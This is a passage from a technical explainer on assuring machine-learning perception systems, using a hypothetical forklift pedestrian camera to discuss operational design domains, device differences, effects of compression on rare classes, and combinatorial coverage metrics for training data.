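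The label rule is adapted from *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, which took it from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). A label also has to suit the use of the output. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of a system that must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. Because a person's body has width, the labellers need to know which part to mark, and the guidance suggests the part closest to the roadway. For a forklift, the equivalent would be the part closest to the vehicle.

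### A floor that reflects people

The makers of the hypothetical forklift camera recorded their pilot data in a dry August. In October, drivers complained that the truck braked for people nowhere near it, always after the cleaners had washed the floor. The wet concrete reflected people, so a standing person appeared twice in the image, once upright and once upside down below their feet.

The software estimates distance from the lower edge of the detector's box, which it assumes is where the feet touch the floor. Suppose the camera is 2 metres above the floor and a person 1.7 metres tall stands 8 metres away. If the box includes the person's whole reflection in the floor, its lower edge matches a point only 8 × 2 / (2 + 1.7) = 4.3 metres away. If the detector instead reports the reflection as a second person, a rule that discards any detection directly below another would remove it, but would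 also discard a person crouching in front of a standing colleague.

The floor therefore becomes a factor, dry or wet, which doubles the 198 combinations to 396. Someone proposes deleting rain with a dry floor, but those combinations stay because a truck waiting inside on dry concrete can have rain in view. The labelling instructions also change to say that a reflection is not part of the person. Labellers need to know this to apply the 10 per cent rule correctly, because a box that includes the reflection is twice as tall as the person and breaks the rule.

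Specialists can overlook the same factor. Shahbeigi and colleagues start from an expert list of thirty things that degrade a car camera's images, and they note that it omits surface reflections that create ghost objects. (Many of the thirty, such as a misaligned lens, vary from one camera to the next and need separate treatment.)

### What each source of factors misses

A published taxonomy is a quick way to start, and it includes conditions that have not yet occurred at the makers' own site. But it reflects the purpose it was written for. Kurzidem and colleagues borrowed from standards on climatic conditions and human body measurements, and they claim that complying with the climatic standards ensures that their ODD considers all relevant environmental conditions. This seems too strong, because a climate standard covers what equipment must withstand. It can miss a condition such as a shiny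 floor, which does not damage the camera but can affect its images. The same paper advises extending the ODD when a factor first thought irrelevant turns out to affect safety.

Incident records contain conditions that have led to harm, including combinations that a committee might not imagine. The Tesla investigation, for example, gives reason to list glare, fog and airborne dust for any outdoor camera. But a new product has no incidents of its own, and a failure to detect a person is rarely recorded if that person is unharmed. Crash records also don't show how common a condition is in ordinary use.

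Pilot recordings show how often conditions occur, but only for the sites, seasons and shifts they cover. The labels also limit what the makers can learn from them. For *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision Annex 2* (2021), Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) compared a dozen driving datasets. It needed the weather and time of day for each image, and only two datasets had both. It chose BDD100K, with 100,000 images, because the other had no object labels. BDD100K's weather values include rainy, snowy, clear and foggy, and its times of day are daytime, night and dawn or dusk. None of these values records whether the sun was shining into the lens, so a team could have images in every category and still not know whether any contained glare. Each attribute also has the value "undefined", and a large "undefined" group would be worth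 inspecting for missing categories.

### Deriving the domain from recordings

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, compute the ODD from data that someone has already collected. They treat each recorded state as a point in a space with one axis per condition, such as speed or altitude. Around each point i they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the functions into a single score for any state x:

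α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

A state with values of 0.6 and 0.5 from two nearby points, and almost nothing from the others, scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues use held-back recordings to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar recordings. If engineers know that certain states lie outside the ODD, the procedure narrows the functions near those states until they score low.

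Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial domains with known boundaries and then on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose operational design domains (ODDs) were also known. The recordings supplied 622,110 points for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Over 99 per cent of the test states that the method accepted were within the known ODD. But it accepted only 59 to 63 per cent of the test states inside the ODD for the vertical system, and 46 to 66 per cent for the horizontal one, depending on the threshold. They attribute this to the recordings, which do not cover large parts of the known ODD.

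The strictest of these thresholds was calibrated to exclude at most 10 per cent of valid states, yet it excluded 41 per cent for the vertical system and 54 per cent for the horizontal one. These rates are consistent with the calibration because the 10 per cent limit applies only to states that resemble the recordings, and the test also included states from the rest of the operational design domain (ODD).

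The method risks becoming circular. If the forklift's makers derived an ODD from their August recordings and then checked those recordings against it, coverage would look excellent because wet floors would be missing from both. More data would not necessarily help, because the method places states along axes that someone has already chosen and cannot add one for the floor. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD omits valid conditions that are missing from the data and includes unsafe conditions that are present. They intend the method to support expert work rather than replace it. It is probably most useful alongside an independently written list. Conditions on the list but outside the derived ODD are candidates for new recordings, and recorded conditions missing from the list may be ones the experts forgot.

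### Checking a dataset against the list

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, start from the safety requirements. They compare the share of each combination of conditions o in the training data, p(o), with its share in the target ODD. Within each combination, they then look at the mix of correct answers, p(y | o), and the variety of images for each answer, p(x | y, o). A forklift dataset might have the right share of low-sun doorways but show a person in only five of them, or show the same two workers every time.

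They then test the model on each combination, using synthetic images where real ones are scarce. The model passes if P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α, where s is its performance, τ is the minimum acceptable value and 1 − α is the required confidence. A model may fail because there are too few examples to judge it (a "data gap") or because the examples clearly show that it performs badly (a "confirmed performance gap"). To limit the work, they test small groups of factors together and use larger groups only for safety-critical combinations.

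The paper proposes a concept and contains no experiment, so it reports no measured gaps. Moustafa and colleagues' formula weights each combination's risk by how often it occurs, so small errors in rare combinations add little to the overall risk, contrary to their claim that such errors can raise it significantly. A rare combination still deserves priority when, according to the hazard analysis, the resulting accidents would be severe.

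In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) of TU Darmstadt looked for gaps in existing driving data for heavy trucks in city traffic, where roundabouts leave a large vehicle little room. They used the GPS tracks of two datasets to look up the roads in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. nuScenes, recorded by a car in Boston and Singapore, contained four roundabouts, and TruckScenes, recorded by a truck in Bavaria, contained ten. They found 33 truck-accessible roundabouts within 10 kilometres of the centre of Darmstadt. They also report that height restrictions, such as those at bridges and underpasses, are largely absent from current datasets, but they give no count.

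The same search found 49 tram crossings in the Darmstadt area and some junctions between roads only about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of a truck. Kroth and colleagues give no matching figures for the existing datasets, so these places are worth recording but may not be gaps in the data. A map also shows little about roadworks or who will be using a roundabout when the truck arrives. Still, the method takes little effort to copy. The forklift's makers could mark every door on the site plan, note which way it faces, and check how many west-facing doors appear in their evening recordings.

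### Can anyone list an open world?

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that the operational domain can be infinite, because traffic situations are endless, and that it changes over time. Kurzidem and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that developers use machine learning precisely where they cannot write an exact specification, for example of what a human looks like. They consider it infeasible to write a complete specification at the outset, and describe the training data as representing the specification. But if the data are the only specification, nobody can check whether the data are sufficient.

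Even an incomplete list can show what the makers don't know about the conditions someone has thought of. An entry such as "snow: no recordings" warns the buyer, and with a restrictive ODD the makers claim nothing about conditions they have not listed. But the truck would still have driven onto the wet floor, because nobody had listed that condition. The makers therefore also need a routine for discovering omissions. Kurzidem and colleagues looked for scenes in which detectors struggled, and found that these included people carrying boxes, people in unusual poses and people in clothing such as fire-protection suits.

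The makers can estimate the chance that the next encounter will bring a combination of conditions they have not yet seen. They divide the number of combinations seen exactly once by the total number of encounters, a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose reviewers describe 500 randomly chosen encounters from the forklift pilot, adding conditions in their own words where the list has none, and 10 combinations occur exactly once. The chance is then about 10 / 500, or 2 per cent. The estimate assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mix as the first 500, so a figure from a dry August would not hold in a wet October.

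## Differences between the device in training and the device in the field

The data depend on the device that records them as well as on the listed site conditions. If the makers of the invented forklift camera mounted two cameras side by side at the same west-facing door, the images would differ because lenses and mounting angles are never identical, and the software may differ too. A model trained only on recordings from one prototype has learned how the door looks through that prototype.

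### How one scene produces different data

A camera's sensor turns light into an electrical signal, and the camera's processor then reduces noise and adjusts the colours. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* that the original signal limits what the later processing can achieve, so no software can recover the image of a person hidden by glare.

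A longer exposure brightens a dark image but blurs movement, and a higher sensitivity setting (ISO) brightens it but can add noise. Suppose a person walks across the forklift's path at 1.6 metres per second, at a distance where one metre covers 160 pixels. The person moves 256 pixels per second in the image, so an exposure of 1/1000 of a second blurs the outline by about a quarter of a pixel, and one of 1/60 of a second by about four pixels. Most cameras set the exposure automatically, and a firmware update that changes how they set it also changes the blur.

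A change in the camera's angle can cause an accident even when the detector finds the person, because the forklift's software calculates distance from where the person's feet appear in the image. With the camera 2 metres above the floor, the feet of a person 8 metres away are 14 degrees below the horizontal. If a knock has tilted the camera 2 degrees further down than the software assumes, the feet appear 2 degrees too high, so the software calculates a distance of 9.4 metres and the truck brakes late.

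The timing of motion sensor readings can also vary. *Using Deep Data Augmentation Training to Address Software and Hardware Heterogeneities* (2018) notes that a phone's computing load can make its sampling rate fluctuate. Darvishi's gesture detector treats 125 readings as two seconds of movement, based on one reading every 16 milliseconds. If a busy processor took a reading only every 20 milliseconds, the 125 readings would span 2.5 seconds, and a hand moving back and forth twice a second would appear to do so 2.5 times a second.

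Makers should store the details in the right-hand column below with every recording, because they can rarely reconstruct them afterwards.

| Source of difference | How it shows in the data | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between units | The same offset, gain or soft focus in everything one unit records | Serial number, component batch, factory measurements |
| Lens and exposure | Objects differ in size or shape; images are darker, noisier or more blurred | Lens model; exposure time, ISO and aperture for each image |
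| Sampling rate | Movements seem too fast or slow; readings are missing | A timestamp for each reading, processor load |
| Mounting position | The floor, the horizon or the direction of gravity shifts | Height, angle, a photograph of the mounting |
| Dirt | A hazy patch stays in place while the scene moves | Date of last cleaning, a reference image |
| Temperature | Noise or offset changes with heat; a cold lens mists over | Temperature inside the device |
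| Ageing | Readings of the same reference change slowly over months | Hours of use, dated reference measurements |
| Firmware | The data change abruptly on the date of an update | Software version and settings, raw readings where possible |

### Experiments on phones, gas sensors and cameras

*Smart Devices are Different* (Stisen et al., 2015), the classic experiment on device differences, tested how well phones and watches could recognise what their users were doing. It used 36 devices of 13 models from four manufacturers, with nine participants. Differences in the sensors, and in how each device handled its readings, significantly impaired recognition. The size of the effect varied with the device and the recognition technique, so a result from one phone did not predict the result on another. Manufacturers have since replaced all those models, and current ones may differ less. The experiment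 is a good reason to check for device differences, but a maker can't use it to predict how large they will be in a new product.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heterogeneity Activity Recognition* (2015) lists 43.9 million readings, but the relevant numbers for judging how devices differ are its 36 devices and 13 device models.

A gas sensor's readings can change as it ages, even when the gas is the same. In *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, Vergara and colleagues (2012) exposed an array of 16 metal-oxide sensors to six volatile compounds over three years. They used the same array and gas-delivery system throughout and tightly controlled the conditions, so changes in the readings came mainly from the sensors themselves. They call sensor drift the most challenging problem in chemical sensing, and they combined several classifiers to keep telling the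 gases apart as the readings changed. In less controlled settings, a gas-recognition model can become unusable within weeks or months. Randomly splitting such recordings into training and test sets would hide the problem, because the training set would contain examples from every stage of the sensors' ageing.

For cameras, Baek and colleagues built a dark room with a large screen, two ceiling lamps and an adjustable camera. They displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 classes and photographed each one with the lamps on and off, using automatic exposure and either 27 or 64 manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs, and those of the same picture differ only in lighting and camera settings.

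Some camera settings destroyed the features a model needs, and more training cannot help with those images. Choosing better settings improved accuracy so much that EfficientNet, a comparatively light network, performed about as well as much heavier ones, which may not fit on an edge device. Automatic exposure is designed to produce images that people find pleasing, but the best settings for the model were not necessarily the ones people prefer. Existing methods of out-of-distribution detection performed poorly on the photographs, so makers can't rely on such a check to detect a badly exposed image.

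The pictures on the screen were still, so a slow shutter brightened them without the motion blur that a walking person would cause. The screen also emitted its own light, unlike a person in a dark aisle. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) addresses the second weakness with ImageNet-ES Diverse, 192,000 photographs of objects that do not emit light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these objects are printed pictures, photographed under six kinds of lighting instead of two. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* also introduces Lens, a method that chooses the camera settings for each scene. Lens is promising for a forklift that drives from a dark aisle into sunlight, but printed pictures are also flat and motionless, so the makers would have to repeat the test with real people.

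### Calibration or more devices

Makers can correct the readings before they reach the model, or they can train the model on enough devices that it tolerates the differences.

Calibration corrects a device by comparing its readings with a known input. An accelerometer at rest should read +1 g when one axis points up and −1 g when it points down, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If one unit reads +1.05 g and −0.97 g, its offset is the average, 0.04 g, and its scale factor is half the difference, 1.01. The software subtracts 0.04 g from every reading on that axis and divides by 1.01. With these two factory measurements, the software can correct the unit's readings of every later movement, including movements that never occurred in the training data.

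Calibration works only while the error stays the same and the reading still contains the information the model needs. A gas sensor that drifts needs new reference measurements, perhaps every few weeks. If a camera's lens is badly out of focus, calibration cannot recover a distant face from the image.

Normalisation rescales a recording using its own statistics, typically by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It is easy to apply because it needs no reference input, but it can remove information that the model needs. For example, a gesture detector distinguishes movement from idleness partly by signal strength. If the software rescales every two-second window to the same strength, the faint noise of a sensor lying on a table becomes as strong as the signal from a wave of the hand. A fixed scale calculated from the training data avoids this problem but does not correct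 for differences between devices.

Training on more varied data can help where calibration cannot. Baek and colleagues added photographs taken under varied light and camera settings to the usual digitally altered training images. The model then did better on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C, a test set of digitally degraded images. Simulating device differences, as *Using Deep Data Augmentation Training* proposes, costs less than buying and mounting dozens of devices, but it covers only the differences that developers anticipate.

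The number of devices matters more here than the number of recordings. Suppose one forklift camera in ten leaves the factory with slightly soft focus. If the makers collect all their data with five cameras, the chance that none of the five has the fault is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59 per cent. Taking another 10,000 images with the same five cameras would not change that chance. The makers would need 29 cameras to bring it below 5 per cent.

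For a safety device, it makes sense to use calibration to correct differences that are stable and easy to measure, such as tilt, offset and timing, so that a small model doesn't have to use its limited capacity to learn them. The money for extra devices is better spent on capturing differences that calibration cannot undo, such as soft focus, noise and scratches. In both cases, the makers still need to test on units that supplied no training data.

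### Rare cases after compression

Developers commonly shrink a model to fit the device by quantisation or pruning. Quantisation stores the model's numbers at lower precision, often as integers. If the numbers lie between −1 and 1, for example, 8 bits allow steps of about 0.008 and 4 bits about 0.13. Pruning removes connections by setting their numbers to zero.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) tested whether compression harms all classes equally. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 30 times at each level of pruning to separate the effect of compression from chance. In the table below, a class is affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did.

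| Version of the model | Overall accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – |
| 50% of connections removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 90% of connections removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit integers | 76.46% | 119 |

Some affected classes did better than average, but the losses were much larger than the gains. Hooker and colleagues tested each class at the 5 per cent level, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance even if compression had no uneven effect. The counts in their table still need correcting for this. The count for 16-bit numbers is barely above 50, while the count for 90 per cent pruning is far above it.

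The experiment provides more evidence about difficult images than about rare ones. Hooker and colleagues selected images for which pruned models usually gave a different answer from the originals, and asked 85 people to describe a sample. About 44 per cent of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9 per cent of other images. One in five was mislabelled or contained too little information to label, compared with one in eleven of the others. In a separate set of celebrity faces, however, uncommon attributes were over-represented among the images whose predictions changed.

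Better evidence about rarity comes from medical images. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used skin photographs and a set of chest X-rays in which the most common class had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. They pruned two networks by four methods, removing up to 95 per cent of the connections. It generally took less pruning for rarer classes to lose a fifth of their score than for common ones, and rarer classes lost more at 95 per cent. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network develops spare connections for classes that appear often in training and relies on only a few for the rest.

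The pruning method made a large difference. With SNIP, the best method, which keeps the connections that most affect the training error, performance declined gradually as more connections were removed. Removing the smallest weights worked well at first and then failed abruptly. The experiment's design may explain part of this difference, because Khalid and colleagues trained the SNIP networks after pruning but did not retrain the others.

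Starting with a small network can have a similar effect. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 90 image classifiers with between 22,000 and 19.8 million parameters. In one family, the smallest model got 10 per cent right on its five hardest classes and 78 per cent on its five easiest. A model about 200 times larger got 53 and 94 per cent. They conclude that a model shrunk for a microcontroller will lose accuracy on rare classes first, but every class in their data had the same number of images, so the result applies to hard classes rather than rare ones. For the forklift, a crouching person in low sun is probably both hard to recognise and rare.

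*CropCop* (2026) follows one model from the workstation to the file intended for a phone. The model recognises 120 plant conditions. On 16,363 test images, the large reference network scores 98.51 per cent and the final 8-bit version of a smaller network scores almost the same, 98.46 per cent. The result is different when the classes are grouped by their number of training images and measured with F1, a score out of 100 that combines misses and false alarms.

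| Training images per class | Number of classes | F1, large network | F1, final small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 17 | 91.17 | 88.60 |
| 100–199 | 12 | 92.84 | 90.05 |
| 200–499 | 38 | 97.91 | 97.85 |
| 500–999 | 30 | 99.07 | 98.98 |
| 1,000 or more | 23 | 98.60 | 98.81 |

Average F1 across all classes fell by 0.64 points. The smaller network accounted for 0.60 points of the drop, and the conversion to 8 bits for only about 0.02. Some of the rare classes have so few test images that one or two errors change their scores substantially, so the group averages are more reliable than any single class's score.

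Other recent work also finds pruning riskier than quantisation. For Whisper, a speech recogniser, *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that pruning half the connections more than doubled one gap in performance between Black and Asian speakers, while quantising to fewer than 8 bits had a statistically significant effect on only one accent group. The review in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons on language models that favour quantisation, but describes the effect of compression on bias as an open question. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) cites studies in which moderate quantisation made language models fairer. In its own experiments with 11 compression methods, models often stayed fairly confident in answers that compression had made wrong. If vision models behave similarly,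 a fallback triggered by low confidence may miss these errors.

Pruning is also less useful for the networks that edge devices tend to use. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026) found that it was much less effective on networks designed to be small, such as MobileNet-V2, because they have few spare connections to remove.

Quantisation can still reduce accuracy when the image is already poor. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) converted an image classifier called DeiT-small to 4 bits. Its accuracy fell from 79.9 to 78.9 per cent on clean images, but from 39.5 to 33.8 per cent on images with severely altered contrast. The altered contrast alone lowered accuracy by 40 points, and quantisation lowered it by nearly six more. The accuracy of a second network, ResNet50, hardly changed, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, so this is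 weak evidence that quantisation is harmless.

The pattern is less clear for object detectors. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) compared five sizes of the YOLO12 detector. Light noise lowered the score of the original medium-sized model by 13.3 per cent and that of its 8-bit version by 17.2 per cent. Blur lowered the 8-bit version's score slightly less than the original's, by 11.0 per cent compared with 12.3 per cent. Developers choose the range of the 8-bit numbers by running sample images through the network, and adding degraded images to this sample seldom made the 8-bit models more robust.

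These results justify caution about heavy pruning and 4-bit storage. Converting a model to 8 bits is often nearly harmless, but the smallest YOLO12 detector lost 18 per cent of its score on clean images, so the makers have to measure the effect on their own model.

### From the production sensor to the final test

The simplest way to avoid a mismatch is to collect the data with the sensor, lens and housing that the product will use. If the first recordings came from a prototype, the makers can mount it beside a production camera and record the same scenes with both. Running the model on the paired images shows how much the change of camera reduces its accuracy.

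The makers should also vary the units and their mountings. If installers can set the forklift camera's angle to within 2 degrees, some recordings should come from each end of that range. Each unit should record both people and empty aisles, in as many kinds of light as possible. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise the camera instead of the people. *CropCop* demonstrates the risk with a simple classifier that was given only the technical metadata of plant image files, not the images themselves. It identified the right condition 20.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent by chance, because the way people took the pictures was related to what the pictures showed.

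When the software changes, the makers can replay raw recordings on the device through the old and new versions of the complete processing chain and compare the results after each stage. This can reveal faults such as red and blue in the wrong order, a different method of resizing, or pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. In *CropCop*, even saving the 8-bit model in its final file format changed six of the 16,363 decisions. Two correct answers became wrong, three wrong answers became correct, and one wrong answer changed to a different wrong answer. That test ran on a server, so the results on a phone could differ.

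Replay cannot reproduce anything that happens before the camera stores the raw image. If new firmware uses a longer exposure, the old recordings still have the old exposure, so the makers need to record new scenes. The same applies to a new lens or a different mounting height.

The last check is to compare the compressed model with the original on each slice of the data, using the same recordings and the same rate of false alarms. Hooker and colleagues' method of looking for images on which the two versions disagree needs no labels, so the makers can run both versions on thousands of recordings and have people inspect only the disagreements. This will not find a person whom both versions miss.

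Suppose the original forklift model misses people in 25 of 1,000 low-sun encounters and the compressed one misses them in 40. The compressed model misses 20 people whom the original detects, and detects 5 whom the original misses. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about once in 250 tests, so the loss is probably real. If only 1 per cent of the encounters in a test set were in low sun, this loss would raise the overall miss rate by 0.015 percentage points. The makers could try a milder form of compression or a device with more memory, and repeat the comparison on the same 1,000 encounters.

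## Measuring which conditions the dataset contains

Once the makers of the hypothetical forklift camera have listed the conditions, they can label each image with its values, such as "low sun, clear, crouching, dark clothing", and count the images with each label. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only the original four factors (light, air, posture and clothing).

### Counting pairs of conditions

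The four factors give 144 full combinations. A less demanding check is to count pairs of values from different factors, such as low sun and crouching. Light and air give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, posture and clothing give 3 × 3 = 9, and each of the other four ways of choosing two factors gives 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 73. Every image contains six of these pairs.

Two-way combinatorial coverage is the share of all valid pairs that appear in a dataset D:

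CC₂(D) = |D₂| / |U₂|

Here U₂ is the set of all valid pairs, D₂ is the set of pairs that appear in D, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". If the forklift's training data contain 58 of the 73 pairs, coverage is 58 / 73, or 79 per cent.

The list of the 15 missing pairs is more useful than the percentage. If low sun never occurs with crouching, 4 × 3 = 12 full combinations are also missing, and recording people crouching on a few sunny evenings could start to fill that gap.

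The number of pairs stays manageable as factors are added. Adding the forklift's place and floor factors raised the number of valid combinations to 396, but there are only 130 valid pairs. Ten factors with four values each would give over a million full combinations but only 720 pairs.

However, a dataset can contain every pair and still lack most combinations. Sixteen well-chosen images can include all 73 pairs of the original list, which would leave 128 of the 144 combinations without an image.

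Cody and Freeman (2023) note in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* that most faults in ordinary software involve two, three or four interacting parts. It is therefore sensible to test software on small groups of values. This approach may not carry over to a trained model, which needs repeated examples.

Coverage also falls as the groups get larger. In examples collected by NIST, the US standards institute, one set of tests for spacecraft control covered 94 per cent of pairs, 83 per cent of triples and 67 per cent of groups of four. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, provides a manual for a tool that does the counting. For the forklift, it makes sense to search broadly using pairs, then check for the specific larger combinations that the hazard analysis ranked highest.

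### Comparing the training data with a pilot log

Pair coverage gives all 73 pairs the same weight, although some may never occur at the customer's site. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two datasets with each other instead. Set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) is the share of value combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. For pairs in the field data F and the training data T, the formula is:

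SDCC₂(F, T) = |F₂ \ T₂| / |F₂|

The numerator counts the pairs that appear in the field data but not in the training data. A result of 0 means the training data contain every pair in the field data, and 1 means they contain none. If the forklift's pilot log contains 50 pairs and 8 of them are absent from the training data, SDCC is 8 / 50 = 0.16.

The result depends on the order of the two datasets. Since 42 pairs appear in both, 16 of the 58 training pairs are absent from the pilot log, and swapping the datasets gives 16 / 58 = 0.28. That higher figure may only mean that the pilot ended before winter, and it is not evidence against the training data. Seven of the 73 pairs appear in neither dataset, so SDCC does not reveal them in either order.

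The makers should also count how many encounters contain a missing pair. With eight missing pairs, SDCC would be 0.16 whether those pairs appeared in 9 of the pilot log's 500 encounters or in 90.

### Do missing pairs predict errors?

Most of the experiments on this question are from before 2025 and used small datasets. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and which of 25 regions it falls in on a map of the images made by a second network. They separated out the rotated images that had at least one pair of factor values absent from the training data.

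| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs in the training data | Accuracy, at least one pair missing | Images with a missing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 161 of 10,000 |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 1,683 of 10,000 |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 3,152 of 10,000 |

Images with a missing pair were clearly harder at every angle. But the SDCC of a whole test set predicted overall accuracy on that set poorly. The forklift's makers need to know the share of test pairs absent from the training images, and this was 0.07 both at 15 degrees, where accuracy was 95 per cent, and at 75 degrees, where accuracy was 20 per cent. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs absent from the test images, rose steadily as accuracy fell.

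Cody and colleagues present this as a refutation of critics who had found no link between coverage and error. But those critics had examined a different measure, how much of a network's internal structure a set of tests activates. The link also depended on the choice of factors. Early trials without the map factor showed no correlation, because rotating a digit hardly changes its loops or its ink. The score can therefore be reassuring even when the list of factors omits the one causing the errors.

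Another comparison shows why the number of affected images matters. Cody and colleagues trained one network on digits rotated by 15 degrees and another on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, then tested both at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. SDCC was almost the same, at 0.078 for the single angle and 0.070 for the three. But the number of test images with a missing pair fell from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000, and overall accuracy rose from about 73 to 85 per cent. The comparison was uneven because the second network had 3,000 more training images and was trained on one of the test angles.

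Cody and Freeman looked for the same link in six small public datasets, which had between 178 and 3,810 examples and covered subjects such as wine, rice grains and breast cancer. They also tested whether counts of combinations distinguished a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes more clearly after metric learning, which transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. At least one transformation did better than the original data in 10 of 18 comparisons. Metric learning made no significant difference in 5 comparisons and did worse in all three for rice.

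These results are probably too favourable. Cody and Freeman report the best of three transformations for each comparison, and they fitted the transformations to all the data, including the test examples. They also used the reverse measure, the share of training combinations absent from a group of test examples. A smaller group contains fewer combinations, so more are absent from it, whatever the reason for the mistakes. A classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time makes one ninth as many mistakes as correct predictions. This could explain part of the difference they found between the two groups, and why the measure appeared to work better for more accurate classifiers.

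A more realistic test gave a much weaker result. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, trained software that plans a car's path on recordings from Singapore and tested it in Boston. They described each scene with nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or following another vehicle, and counted how often the same set of patterns occurred in the Singapore data:

coverage = min(n, count) / n

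where n is the number of occurrences they considered sufficient. Because complex scenes probably need more examples, they multiplied coverage by one minus a complexity score. The correlation between the result and the planner's errors was only about −0.09 to −0.10. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the errors. Braat and colleagues suggest that the nine patterns may leave out things that affect the planner, and that a planner can also get an unfamiliar scene right, for example by staying put behind a stationary car.

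A missing pair is a good reason to record more data or to inspect the model's output in those conditions. The makers cannot tell from an SDCC of 0.16 how often the camera will miss a person.

### Checking every combination

In their 2026 study of completeness, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) apply a stricter criterion than pairwise coverage. They require at least one data point in every full combination of conditions, after removing the combinations that do not need checking. Their test case is an experimental neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close.

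The engineers first merge related conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain, although the aircraft example had too few conditions to need this. They then work out how the remaining conditions depend on one another and remove combinations that are impossible or not critical. Next, they divide each condition into ranges, called bins, which should be narrower where small differences affect safety. Finally, they count the combinations of bins that contain data and list the empty ones.

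For the aircraft, Stefani and colleagues used 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for the aircraft's own vertical speed and 60 for the number of seconds until the closest approach. That gives 192,000 combinations. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a conflict means coming within 100 feet vertically. With τ seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the altitude difference is at most

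100 + 53.3 × τ feet

At ten seconds, the limit is 633 feet. Removing combinations above the limit, and those in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, left 76,416, a reduction of about 60 per cent.

The researchers then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The data covered 6,455 of the original combinations, but the researchers had already removed more than two thirds of those. The other 2,001 made up only 2.62 per cent of the remaining combinations. This low figure is unsurprising because the earlier simulations had other purposes. The useful result is the list of 74,415 empty combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulation runs.

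Other decisions reduced the list far more than the 60 per cent cut did. The list would have had 55.3 million combinations if it had included the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice. Stefani and colleagues gave each of these two variables a single bin, and the other aircraft flew level in every scenario. Even a score of 100 per cent would therefore not measure coverage of encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends towards the one with the system.

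They also state that the reduction discards no combination that matters for safety. The altitude limit supports this claim as long as the other aircraft stays level. Removing aircraft that are moving apart is less convincing, because a wrong instruction to climb could send a descending aircraft back towards the other one. Similarly, the forklift's makers should keep cases where people are walking away from the truck, because they may turn round.

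This method gives every combination equal weight, so one that occurs daily counts as much as one that rarely occurs. Stefani and colleagues would let engineers filter out very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees.

### Checking the proportions

Judging representativeness requires a target to compare the data with. In their 2026 companion paper, Stefani and colleagues recommend deriving the target from real-world data if possible. The fallbacks, in order of preference, are simulations, physical or statistical reasoning, and expert judgement or existing standards. They also recommend recording the reasons for the choice. For the forklift, the target is the share of each kind of lighting in the field.

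A common way to compare a dataset with its target is the chi-squared test, which adds up the differences between observed and expected counts:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

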